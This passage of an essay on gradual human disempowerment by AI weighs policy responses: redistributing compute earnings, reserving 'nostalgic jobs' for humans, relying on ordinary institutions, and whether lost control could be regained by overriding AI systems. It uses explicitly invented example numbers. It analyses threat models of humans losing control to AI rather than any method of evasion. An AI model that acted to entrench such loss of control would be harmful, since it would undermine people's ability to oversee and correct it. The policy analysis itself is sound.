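People who own the machines do not need wages, so Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns, or else paying everyone a universal income. Either way, replacing everyone's old wages would take a smaller share of output as compute grows. In the table of invented numbers, that share falls from 40 per cent when compute is 100 to less than 1 per cent when it is 10,000.

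That is a serious point in favour of redistribution, and it makes mass poverty look avoidable, but it does less to show that people would keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the whole burden onto the state, which must keep serving citizens whose taxes and labour it no longer needs. Drago and Laine (2025), in *Intelligence Curse*, expect powerful people in that position to have an incentive to break the social contract, much as rulers with oil money often have. They may not act on it, and a democracy that wrote the payments into its constitution early would be much safer than one that waited. If people and machines compete for land or energy, however, the cost of living will rise with the price of those resources.

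Ownership also depends on whoever enforces it. It did not save Britain's landowners, and Beren Millidge adds that aristocrats still hold power mostly in poor countries that never fully industrialised and that other countries outcompeted. Aristocrats could keep their power, but doing so badly hurt their countries. Broad public ownership might be sturdier than aristocratic ownership because far more people would defend it, though they would need a way to do so.

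A law could instead preserve the need for people. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for humans even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when full automation is possible. Unlike a universal income, this approach gives human judges and lawmakers real authority as well as a salary. But Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation benefits workers at the expense of an increasing fraction of output, so the temptation to repeal the law grows every year, especially if a rival country never passed one.

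### Control through ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that people will run out of essential work, because someone will have to direct and supervise the AI. If they are right, the economy would still need people where decisions are made. Implicit alignment would therefore survive, income would remain an acceptable proxy, and the British precedent would be more useful than it looks.

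Restrepo's assumptions imply the opposite, because he counts decision-making among the bottlenecks that machines take over. So the disagreement is about whether AI can supervise AI better and more cheaply than people can, and whether firms that keep human supervisors lose business to firms that do not. Researchers can observe both. The slow adoption that Thompson and colleagues describe would at least give institutions time to respond.

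In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient without extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. They also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their position, because ordinary institutions can keep people in control only if they act. But it doesn't justify extraordinary powers, which could concentrate control in fewer hands.

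### Taking control back

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible". Restrepo's AI-free zone suggests it could be reversed, because people who dislike the new economy could in principle return to the old one and live as well as before. They would need affordable land and energy, the skills the old economy required, and permission to leave, and any of these could be gone after a few decades.

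An economy with more compute would also lose a larger share of its output by switching off its machines. In the invented example, the loss would be 60 per cent when compute is 100 and more than 99 per cent when it is 10,000. People living on wages alone would lose only a fifth of their income, which would fall from 100 to 80. But if the public had been receiving half of all output, its income would fall from 5,050 to 80. People would therefore be less willing to give up the machines in a country that had redistributed the gains well.

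Switching off every AI system is the hardest way to reverse disempowerment. A society could instead keep the systems and change their instructions, as long as some people still had the legal authority, technical knowledge and physical access to do it. Irreversibility is therefore a risk that depends on early choices, and "effectively irreversible" is too strong as a prediction. Governments can test their own position now, for example by having a ministry overrule its AI systems for a week and recording which decisions its staff could still make and carry out.
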